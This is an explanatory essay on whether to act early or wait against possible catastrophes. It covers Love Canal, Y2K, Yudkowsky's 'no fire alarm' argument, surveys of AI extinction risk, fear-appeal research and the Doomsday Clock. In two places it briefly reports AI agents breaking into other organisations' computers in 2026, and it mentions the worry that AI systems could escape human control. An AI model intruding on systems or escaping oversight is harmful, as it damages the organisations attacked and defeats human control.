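This arithmetic treats a loss of 200 as twenty times as bad as a loss of 10, and some people would reject that for catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich discuss Sunstein's example of three problems. One will certainly kill 200 people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each kills 200 people on average. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He feared governments would often put it last. In most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed, people did prefer a small chance of many deaths to a greater chance of fewer,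 but the questions were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 deaths.

Early action can also fail, especially when nobody yet understands the danger. If acting now works with probability e, its average cost is

10 + 0.1 × (1 − e) × 200 = 30 − 20e.

Waiting is then cheaper if q is above e − 0.45. If early action works 80% of the time, a late response needs to work only 35% of the time. This assumes the government gets only one attempt. If it can try again after an early failure, with the same chance q of success, a late response has to work at least 42.5% of the time for waiting to be better. Starting early is therefore worth more when it leaves time for a second attempt.

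The example also assumes that the government spends the year learning about the danger and is ready to act at the end. Many real delays are different. The Dutch had a committee's calculations of the flood danger well before 1953, and they learned little more by leaving the dikes as they were.

### How alarm spreads

While officials wait for evidence, public alarm may grow until they have to act whatever the evidence shows. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Someone expresses a fear, others repeat it, and it seems more plausible as people hear it more often. They call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and find them in companies and governments as well as among campaigners.

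One of the two parts of a cascade is an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a danger sensibly rely on what others seem to believe. Suppose each household on a street has its own impression of whether the water is safe, each impression has a two-in-three chance of being right, and nobody has any other information. The first two households say the water is dangerous. The third has the opposite impression but is outnumbered two to one, so it also says "dangerous". Every later household says the same whatever its own impression, so nobody learns anything from these later statements. The first two households will both be wrong one time in nine, and the whole street may then be wrong even though everyone reasoned well.

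In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief to win approval or avoid blame. Few politicians want to tell worried parents to wait for more research. If doubters stay quiet, everyone else hears mostly one side and takes the silence for agreement.

### The dispute over Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it and sold the land to the school board for one dollar. A school and houses went up beside it. Chemicals began to surface after heavy rain in the mid-1970s, and in 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read about them in the local newspaper and began going door to door. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and called for pregnant women and children under two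 to move out temporarily. Other residents asked why their health mattered less. The governor, who was in a close election, agreed to move 239 families.

Fear then spread in both ways Kuran and Sunstein describe. Residents who had missed the meetings heard the news from their neighbours, and anyone who questioned the early health studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page report on a leaked study that found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study and later rejected it. That month residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites later that year and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved that Love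 Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

Later research only partly supports them. The state health department traced former residents up to 1996. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea et al., 2008) could not show that the residents' overall death rate differed from the state's. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea et al., 2009) reports 304 cancers among 5,052 residents, which is 0.95 times the number expected from rates elsewhere in the state (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05). A large rise in cancer overall is therefore unlikely for those years, but the data are much weaker for individual cancers. Bladder cancer, for example, was 1.44 times as common as expected, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.16.

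The results for births were less reassuring. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found that children born at Love Canal before the relocation were significantly more likely to be premature than those in the comparison population. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* says the state's research vindicated the sceptics and reports that rates of premature birth were indistinguishable from those across the state. That is hard to reconcile with the finding for children born before the families moved.

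Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, pointed out that researchers could only guess at residents' exposure before 1978, which could hide a real effect, and that many residents were still fairly young in 1996. There is also good evidence of contamination, though Kuran and Sunstein wrote as though there might have been none. State researchers tested blood that residents had given while they still lived nearby, and found three of the eight chemicals they looked for in most of the samples. Levels of two of these were higher in people who had lived closest to the canal.

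The government moved the families, so nobody can now say how healthy they would have been if they had stayed. The later studies provide some evidence of the harm from the years they spent there, but not of how much harm the move prevented.

Kuran and Sunstein say that their argument does not depend on any one example. That is reasonable for a theory of how beliefs spread, but it also means we can't use the theory to identify false alarms. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. On the street with the doubtful water, the first two households are four times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong.

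Sunstein thinks availability can produce neglect as well as panic. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, he wrote in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people who easily remember officials exaggerating a danger may decide there is nothing to fear. He thought this had happened to some residents of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. He recommended reminding people of cases in which things went wrong, and expected that strong feelings would then lead them to focus on the outcome instead of the odds. This approach relies on probability neglect, so it could work just as well for a trivial danger. People may also remember past warnings incorrectly, since a warning they heeded in time can look just like one that was wrong.

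### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900. Banks, power companies and governments spent years checking and rewriting their software. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at 300 to 600 billion dollars. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger.

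But the day would also have been quiet if the repairs had worked. Suppose someone thought beforehand that unrepaired computers had a 50% chance of causing serious failures, and that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing them. After a quiet New Year, she should lower her probability that the danger was real only slightly, from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47%.

Computers that nobody had repaired properly before 2000 give some evidence of whether the repairs were needed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women because of the date, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. But Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less than Britain or the United States, had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on old software and benefited from corrections that foreign suppliers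 had already made. The danger was probably real for some systems, while others would probably have been cheaper to repair after they failed, but it is hard to say how much of the money went on each.

The writer Nassim Taleb, whom Yudkowsky quotes, observed that anyone can add up the cost of preventing a rare disaster, while the benefit is hard to establish. The government in the waiting example has the same problem. If q is below 0.55, it should act at once. In nine cases out of ten the danger was never real, and in the tenth the action prevents the disaster. No disaster occurs either way, so critics can say that the government wasted 10.

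### Two diagnoses of the fear of AI

People on each side of the argument about AI accuse the other side of misjudging the danger by relying on what comes easily to mind. Sceptics often say that science fiction has made an AI catastrophe too easy to imagine. Most people have seen a film such as *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on their makers, and such stories make the danger seem likely.

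The detail in such stories may add to the effect. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one. Someone who finds a detailed account of an AI takeover convincing may be making the same mistake.

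The opposite diagnosis is that people discount an AI catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened. The closest thing they can remember is a film they know to be fiction, so a warning that sounds like its plot may be easier to dismiss. Those who take this view can also point out that films about pandemics, asteroid strikes and nuclear war do not make those events any less likely.

Both diagnoses could be true of the same person, who might worry too much about armed robots and never consider a less cinematic danger, such as software that a whole economy depends on and nobody can safely switch off.

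### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Anyone who wants to wait before acting on AI needs a way to know when to stop waiting. In 2020 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", achievements such as self-driving cars that would show human-level AI was getting closer. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that we should worry much sooner if there might not be ample time between those achievements and human-level AI. In the waiting example's terms, a sign that comes too late leaves q close to zero.

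The best-known case against waiting for a sign is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The essay is about how anyone would know that AGI was near, and its argument is not evidence that AGI would cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky begins with Latané and Darley's experiments, in which a room slowly filled with smoke. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, only 10% of participants reacted. He thinks people hesitate in such cases mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

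Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would serve as an alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, rather than that machines were close to general intelligence. The program AlphaGo later mastered the game of Go with methods he considered more general, but others could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy.

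Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to recognise the moment. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. He once spoke to a panel of leading researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers.

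Wright and Fermi are striking examples partly because they were so wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges that other people said "fifty years" and were right, but he argues that the two situations feel the same to the person making the forecast.

This affects the waiting example, which assumed that a year always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that if the danger is real, a convincing sign appears in time with probability r, and that the government does nothing without one. If a late response works 80% of the time, waiting costs

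0.1 × (r × 50 + (1 − r) × 200) = 20 − 15r.

This is less than 10 only if r is above two-thirds. Yudkowsky in effect puts r close to zero.

He predicted that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish, but the heads of leading AI companies now say openly that it may be only years away. He also predicted that researchers would disagree about what the signs mean, and they still do, even after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

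Yudkowsky's argument is also about events, whereas people install fire alarms and practise obeying them. One reader of the essay suggested choosing a more or less arbitrary advance in AI and training people to respond to it. Governments could agree on such a threshold beforehand. Like a fire alarm, it would not have to be an accurate sign of danger, but governments would have to agree on it while they still disagreed about the danger.

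Yudkowsky borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky argues that someone with good reasons to wait should be able to say what needs doing, when to start and how long it will take. If they can't, he thinks they are just procrastinating.

### Why naming a bias does not settle the question

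A bias can explain why someone holds a belief, but people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* may be right, and so may someone who is calm only because nothing has happened so far. To correct for a bias, we would also need to know its size. Because there were records of how many Americans died from botulism, psychologists could show that Americans overestimated the number. There are no such records for an AI catastrophe, so anyone who says that people overestimate the danger must already have an estimate of it.

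Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38%. Both sets of estimates predate most of the AI systems now in use, so opinions may have changed.

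Individual researchers disagree even more. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things would go very badly at 25%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers the risk smaller than that of an asteroid strike. Yudkowsky thinks that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

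The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. Yudkowsky cites an earlier survey in which researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked about automating every occupation, gave 121 years. A reader objected that the second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, two questions with nearly the same meaning produced answers 77 years apart.

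These disagreements affect whether it is better to wait. In the waiting example, where failure costs twenty times as much as acting, a 25% chance that the danger is real makes waiting better only if the late response works more than 85% of the time. At a 5% chance, the late response needs to work only 5% of the time, and at 0.38% waiting is better even if the late response never works. But if failure cost a thousand times as much as acting, someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% should still act now unless the late response would work at least 74% of the time.

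## Do frightening messages lead people to act?

Campaigners who want early action against a danger often try to persuade people by frightening them. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Health and road-safety campaigns have relied on fear appeals for decades, so hundreds of experiments have tested whether they work. Most of these experiments ask people to protect themselves from dangers such as lung cancer or car crashes. Individuals can't protect themselves from a nuclear war in that way, which limits what we can learn from these experiments.

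### Witte's model

By the early 1990s, some experiments had found that more frightening messages changed people more, while others had found that they changed people less or had the opposite of the intended effect. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both results in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She applied it to environmental and technological dangers in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

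According to the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there and does nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials said 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but people tended to think their own homes had less radon than average, and few responded.

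If the threat does seem serious, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether an available action would work and whether she can take it. If the message does not mention an action, she relies on what she already believes. She then weighs efficacy against the threat. If she is confident that sunscreen prevents skin cancer and that she can use it properly, she tries to control the danger by putting some on. If she thinks nothing will help, she tries to control her fear instead. She may refuse to think about skin cancer, deny that she is at risk or decide that the message is manipulative. In this model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

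Witte defines the critical point as the point at which the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach it, so a more frightening message always makes them more willing to act. People who see no remedy reach it at once, and more fear only makes them more defensive. For people in between, a stronger warning increases their willingness to act until they reach the critical point, and then makes them more defensive.

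A model with a turning point can explain almost any single result, because one can always say that the audience had passed that point. But across many experiments, it predicts that frightening messages tend to backfire when they offer no remedy.

### Results from 248 samples

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They collected 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder message, a neutral one or none. They measured the effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals' scores are spread.

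The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If 10% of people would have taken a precaution anyway, an effect of this size would raise that to about 16%. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, the messages increased fear by one standard deviation, which is much larger than the average effect of 0.29.

| Type of message | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
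|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |

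Messages that told people what would work, or that they could do it, had about twice the effect of messages that did not. In the example above, they would raise the share of people who took the precaution from 10% to between 19 and 20%, while the other messages would raise it to 14%. Messages without this information therefore still helped on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. In 21 samples, they compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones and found a difference close to zero (−0.05). The interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, however, so the extra fear could have done a fair amount of good or harm.

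Results of individual experiments vary a good deal around these averages. In an experiment that urged people with bulimia to seek help, the effect was −0.60 without a statement about efficacy and 1.40 with one. This is what Witte would predict, though each comparison involved only 22 people. In another experiment, which used medical records to check what people did, the effect was 0.59 without such a statement and 0.52 with one.

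Researchers still disagree about how to read this evidence. In 2013 Peters, Ruiter and Kok looked only at experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and concluded that a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The larger meta-analysis is more precise, but it mostly compares messages with and without a remedy across different experiments, and researchers may have included efficacy statements more often when the action was easy.

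People may believe in a remedy even when a message does not mention one. A smoker who reads a warning about lung cancer, for example, already knows that he could stop smoking. The lack of a backfire in these experiments is therefore only weak evidence about what happens when people think that nothing can be done.

### From intentions to behaviour

Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, and 145 consisted of university students. About four-fifths of the experiments measured the outcome on the day people received the message. Many measured only what people thought or intended, and intentions are easier to change than behaviour.

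Research on vaccination has the same gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed women in rural Nigeria a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening material, and the two groups were equally likely to get the vaccine. Paying women to get vaccinated did increase uptake, which suggests that the cost of reaching a clinic mattered more than how serious the disease seemed.

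Messages that stressed only how severe a harm would be improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (interval −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed personal risk did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). This is a problem for anyone warning of a rare catastrophe. They can easily convey its severity, but if they are honest they may have to say that it probably won't happen this year.

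Fear also does not determine which action people take. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who pointed out that a frightened person might sell her shares, listen to the weather report or start running.

### A frightening text about climate change

Climate change is closer to the dangers that governments neglect, because nobody can stop it alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on it, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage.

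Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree for each page they finished.

The frightening text increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group (94% credible interval 9.8 to 14.6%), more than any of the other ten methods. Its average effects on belief and policy support were much smaller, and other methods did better on both. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives raised belief the most, by only 2.3 points, and writing a letter to a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Among people whose initial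 belief was below about 65 out of 100, the frightening text reduced support for climate policies, although it made even many sceptics more willing to share.

The frightening text also led people to plant fewer trees than the control group, as did several of the other methods. Vlasceanu and colleagues noticed that the methods with this effect took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers allowed for the time taken, five of the 11 methods increased tree planting, but the frightening text was not one of them. The text may also have made the problem seem so large that planting a few trees felt pointless, which would fit Witte's model. The experiment did not measure whether people felt helpless, so it cannot settle this.

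In every group, people who were willing to share a post also planted more trees on average. This does not support the explanation that people felt they had done enough after sharing, but it does not rule it out, since people who care more about the climate may do more of everything.

Half the participants completed all eight pages and could not have done more, so the task may have missed some benefits of the message. The study also tested only one text and measured responses within minutes of reading. Still, the same message increased an easy action and reduced a more demanding one, so a campaign that judged its success by shares would have learned little about whether people were willing to make an effort.

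### Whether vivid presentation adds anything

Frightening messages are often vivid, with photographs, stories or graphic descriptions. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory research on vividness in 1982 and concluded that its effect on people's judgements was "weak if existent at all". In many experiments, a vivid message changed opinions no more than a plain one with the same content.

Six years later, Collins, Taylor and colleagues suggested why so many people believe vivid messages are more persuasive. In two experiments, participants judged a vivid message to be more persuasive than a plain one, but it changed their own attitudes no more. Campaigners who test a poster by asking people whether it is powerful could therefore overestimate how much it changes attitudes.

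Kisielius and Sternthal proposed in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) that vividness can make a message more persuasive, less persuasive or neither, depending on what it brings to mind. A picture will persuade people if it makes them think of reasons to agree, but it may also remind them of reasons to disagree. A dramatic picture of an asteroid strike could remind one person of the extinction of the dinosaurs and another of a silly film.

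A later meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), is more favourable to vividness. It combined 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. Vivid messages had an average effect size of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. Without the most extreme results, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. The effect on attitudes was also weaker for negative topics, such as disease, than for positive ones, such as an attractive product.

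Even the lower estimates may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which would tend to remove small effects. They thought publication bias was unlikely, but their tests for it fell only just short of statistical significance. Their analysis also did not cover behaviour.

Their definition of vividness was also broad, covering a photograph in place of a diagram, concrete words in place of abstract ones, and one person's testimony in place of neutral information. Testimony had a larger effect on intentions than the other kinds, but it also tells readers that something happened to a particular person. Part of the apparent effect of vividness may therefore come from this extra information.

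In Smith and Shaffer's experiment, readers remembered more arguments when the vivid image was relevant to the point. Blondé and Girandola found no clear sign that relevance also affected persuasion. Studies in which people remembered more did tend to find larger effects on attitudes. But only eight studies had measured both, and a message could be memorable and persuasive for the same reason without one causing the other.

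### Whether people can run out of worry

Some people oppose alarming messages because they think worry about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber and her colleagues call this the finite pool of worry. They found that farmers in the Argentine Pampas became less worried about politics as they became more worried about the climate, although the political risks had not changed.

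Kahn and Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched the internet less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". They also became less likely to say that global warming was happening. These findings seem to provide further support, but they concern attention and belief, and people can search less for something without worrying less about it. Someone who has lost her job may also have a reason to doubt a problem whose solution could cost her money.

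The Covid-19 pandemic was a stronger test because it gave almost everyone a new worry at the same time. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco and colleagues examined surveys and social media posts from the pandemic and found that people paid less attention to climate change, but those who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate.

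An alarming campaign can push other issues down the agenda without making people less worried about them, because issues compete for attention and priority but worry has no fixed total. The evidence that such a campaign uses up people's capacity to care is weaker.

### Reminders of death

Warnings about catastrophes also remind people that they will die. According to terror management theory, which Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon developed in the 1980s, people protect themselves from the fear of death by defending their culture's values and their self-esteem. If so, a warning that mentions mass death could make people more hostile to outsiders and critics of their culture instead of more careful.

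In the best-known type of experiment, American students write about either their own death or something unrelated, such as watching television. They then read one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it. In a 1994 study, Greenberg and colleagues found that students who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay's author more strongly than the others did. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher covered 277 experiments on the theory and found a fairly large average effect.

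The Many Labs 4 project then repeated the essay experiment on a larger scale. In the version published in 2022, 17 laboratories tested 1,550 participants, and some laboratories used a procedure that the theory's supporters had advised on. They found no effect with or without that advice. Supporters replied that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned and that the effect reappeared in part of the data. The organisers accepted that the right conditions might no longer exist or might not be fully understood. Still, campaigners have little reason to expect a poster or a speech to produce an effect that 17 laboratories failed to find. The failure also casts some doubt on the 277 earlier experiments, since journals may have published mainly the successful ones.

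The fear-appeal experiments test the theory more directly, because 89 of the 248 used the word "death". The theory predicts that mentioning death will make a warning less effective when it asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such warnings had an average effect of −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they did not. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the second average came from only six samples, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers counted this as no support, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so the result leaves the question open for that kind of behaviour.

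### Dangers that nobody can reduce alone

Most experiments on fear appeals asked people to do something to protect themselves. People can do little to protect themselves from a nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by AI, though a few measures might help some of them survive. Most people can try to influence governments and companies, but one person's effort has a tiny effect.

Suppose that a million people write to their representatives, and that together they raise the chance of a treaty from 20% to 30%. On average, each letter raises it by

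0.1 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10 million.

A writer's own letter makes almost no difference to her safety. But if the treaty would save 10 million lives, each letter saves one life on average. Whether she thinks the letter is worth writing therefore depends on whether she counts other people's lives and expects enough other people to write too. Witte's model deals mainly with her own safety.

Witte placed fallout from nuclear weapons and accidents at nuclear reactors among the dangers that people find threatening but feel unable to control. She suggested that people who live beside a reactor might manage their fear by denying the danger, ignoring it or joining angry protests. Unlike denial, protest could reduce the danger by leading a government to make the reactor safer or close it. Some of what she called fear control may therefore be the only way to reduce a shared danger.

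The advice to include a remedy probably still applies, but the remedy has to be something people can achieve together. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about accident prevention and the effects of radiation.

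Evidence from climate research is mixed. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that telling people about their own carbon footprints did not change their behavior. In the 63-country experiment, a message about the success of collective action increased support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately, but it did not lead them to plant more trees.

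Fear appeals have a larger effect on single actions than on repeated ones, which suggests that an alarming message may be better at getting people to sign a petition or vote than at getting them to press a government for years. A single action could be enough if a decision is close and a proposal is ready. It is less likely to be enough for a project like the Dutch sea defences, which needed money for decades.

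Some officials can order an inspection or fund a programme, so in Witte's terms they have much more efficacy than the public. A frightening warning might therefore be more useful when addressed to them. But ministers also have to think about budgets and elections, and we can't infer their response from experiments on students.

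## What has the Doomsday Clock achieved?

The Doomsday Clock is a warning to officials as well as the public. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in 1945 by scientists from the American atomic bomb project, presents it as a clock face with the hands close to midnight, which stands for humanity destroying itself.

In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf designed a magazine cover for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with a clock at seven minutes to midnight. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, she chose that time because it looked right on the page, not because of any assessment of risk. The Bulletin began moving the hands to reflect events only after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

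### How experts choose the time

The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the time himself until he died in 1973. He drew on conversations with scientists and policy experts around the world, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. The 18 experts on the Science and Security Board now decide the time, consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates, and announce it each January.

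The experts do not use a formula to set the clock. Rachel Bronson, a former head of the Bulletin, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody gets the time by feeding data into a computer. The board publishes its reasons but gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether 85 seconds means a 1% or a 20% chance of catastrophe this century. The clock also does not measure how much the danger has changed. The 1991 setting of seventeen minutes was twelve times as long as 85 seconds, but that does not mean the danger then was a twelfth of what it is now.

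| Date | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None, since Langsdorf chose it for its appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear weapons, climate change and online disinformation |
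| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on nuclear, climate, biological and technological dangers |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Hostility between the major powers and declining cooperation |

The Clock's settings are an unreliable record of past danger. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war, the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, as it had in 1947 when only one country had the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?* (Kelvey, 2023) that one man was setting the time and the crisis ended before he could change it. He next moved the Clock in 1963, away from midnight, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

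### Artificial intelligence in the 2026 statement

The board announced the clock's present setting, 85 seconds to midnight, on 27 January 2026. ZNetwork's *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026) reproduces the press release, which lists AI among the major factors in the setting, along with nuclear weapons, biological dangers and climate change. The board asked for international guidelines on the use of AI.

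The board gave more detail in a paper on disruptive technologies, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). It worried that someone could use AI to design new pathogens, and that armed forces may build AI into the systems that advise commanders on nuclear weapons. The board thought the military use could be dangerous even if a human always makes the final decision, because the human might depend too heavily on advice that nobody can fully explain. It also criticised the American government for revoking an order on AI safety.

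The board wrote most about false information. It expected AI-generated text and video to make it harder for societies to agree on the facts, and therefore harder to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The board treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. It did not discuss the possibility that AI systems could escape human control, the main worry of many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe. It also did not say how many of the four seconds were due to AI, so we can infer little from the move about how the board's view of AI had changed.

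The Clock has not moved since. The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026) gave the time as 85 seconds to midnight in September, and the web page for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue shows the same setting. Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) says the next announcement is expected in January. Several AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, but people who judged the danger by the Clock would have seen no change.

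### From headlines to treaties

UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) gives the Clock's aim as spurring action rather than spreading fear. The Bulletin's full statement recommends measures to make the world safer and urges readers to press their governments to take them. In its 2018 statement, the board wrote that leaders react when citizens insist. So the Clock is supposed to attract news coverage that makes people concerned enough to demand a change in policy.

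The Clock seems to attract coverage. Wellerstein says that by the 1980s it was appearing in newspaper articles, political cartoons and the comic *Watchmen*. A yearly announcement also gives journalists a reason to write about nuclear weapons when nothing dramatic has happened. But Wellerstein's view is a historian's impression, and a count of stories about the Clock would not show how much extra coverage it produces, because some of those journalists might have written about the same dangers anyway.

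People who notice the Clock may not think about the dangers behind it. In *90 Seconds to Midnight*, Berrigan (2023) describes the comments under a video about the Clock. Some people asked whether they still had to pay their mortgages, or whether the Clock had something to do with Taylor Swift's album *Midnights*. Others seemed frightened and confused about the chance of nuclear war. For the same reason, a rise in internet searches for "Doomsday Clock" would be weak evidence of concern about the dangers. A rise in searches for the treaties or weapons the board had discussed would be better evidence.

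There is little direct evidence on whether the Clock affects public concern. After the board moved it to two minutes to midnight in January 2018, YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 American adults what effect this would have on political figures around the world. No more than 36% chose any one answer. The poll did not ask whether the announcement had changed respondents' own views.

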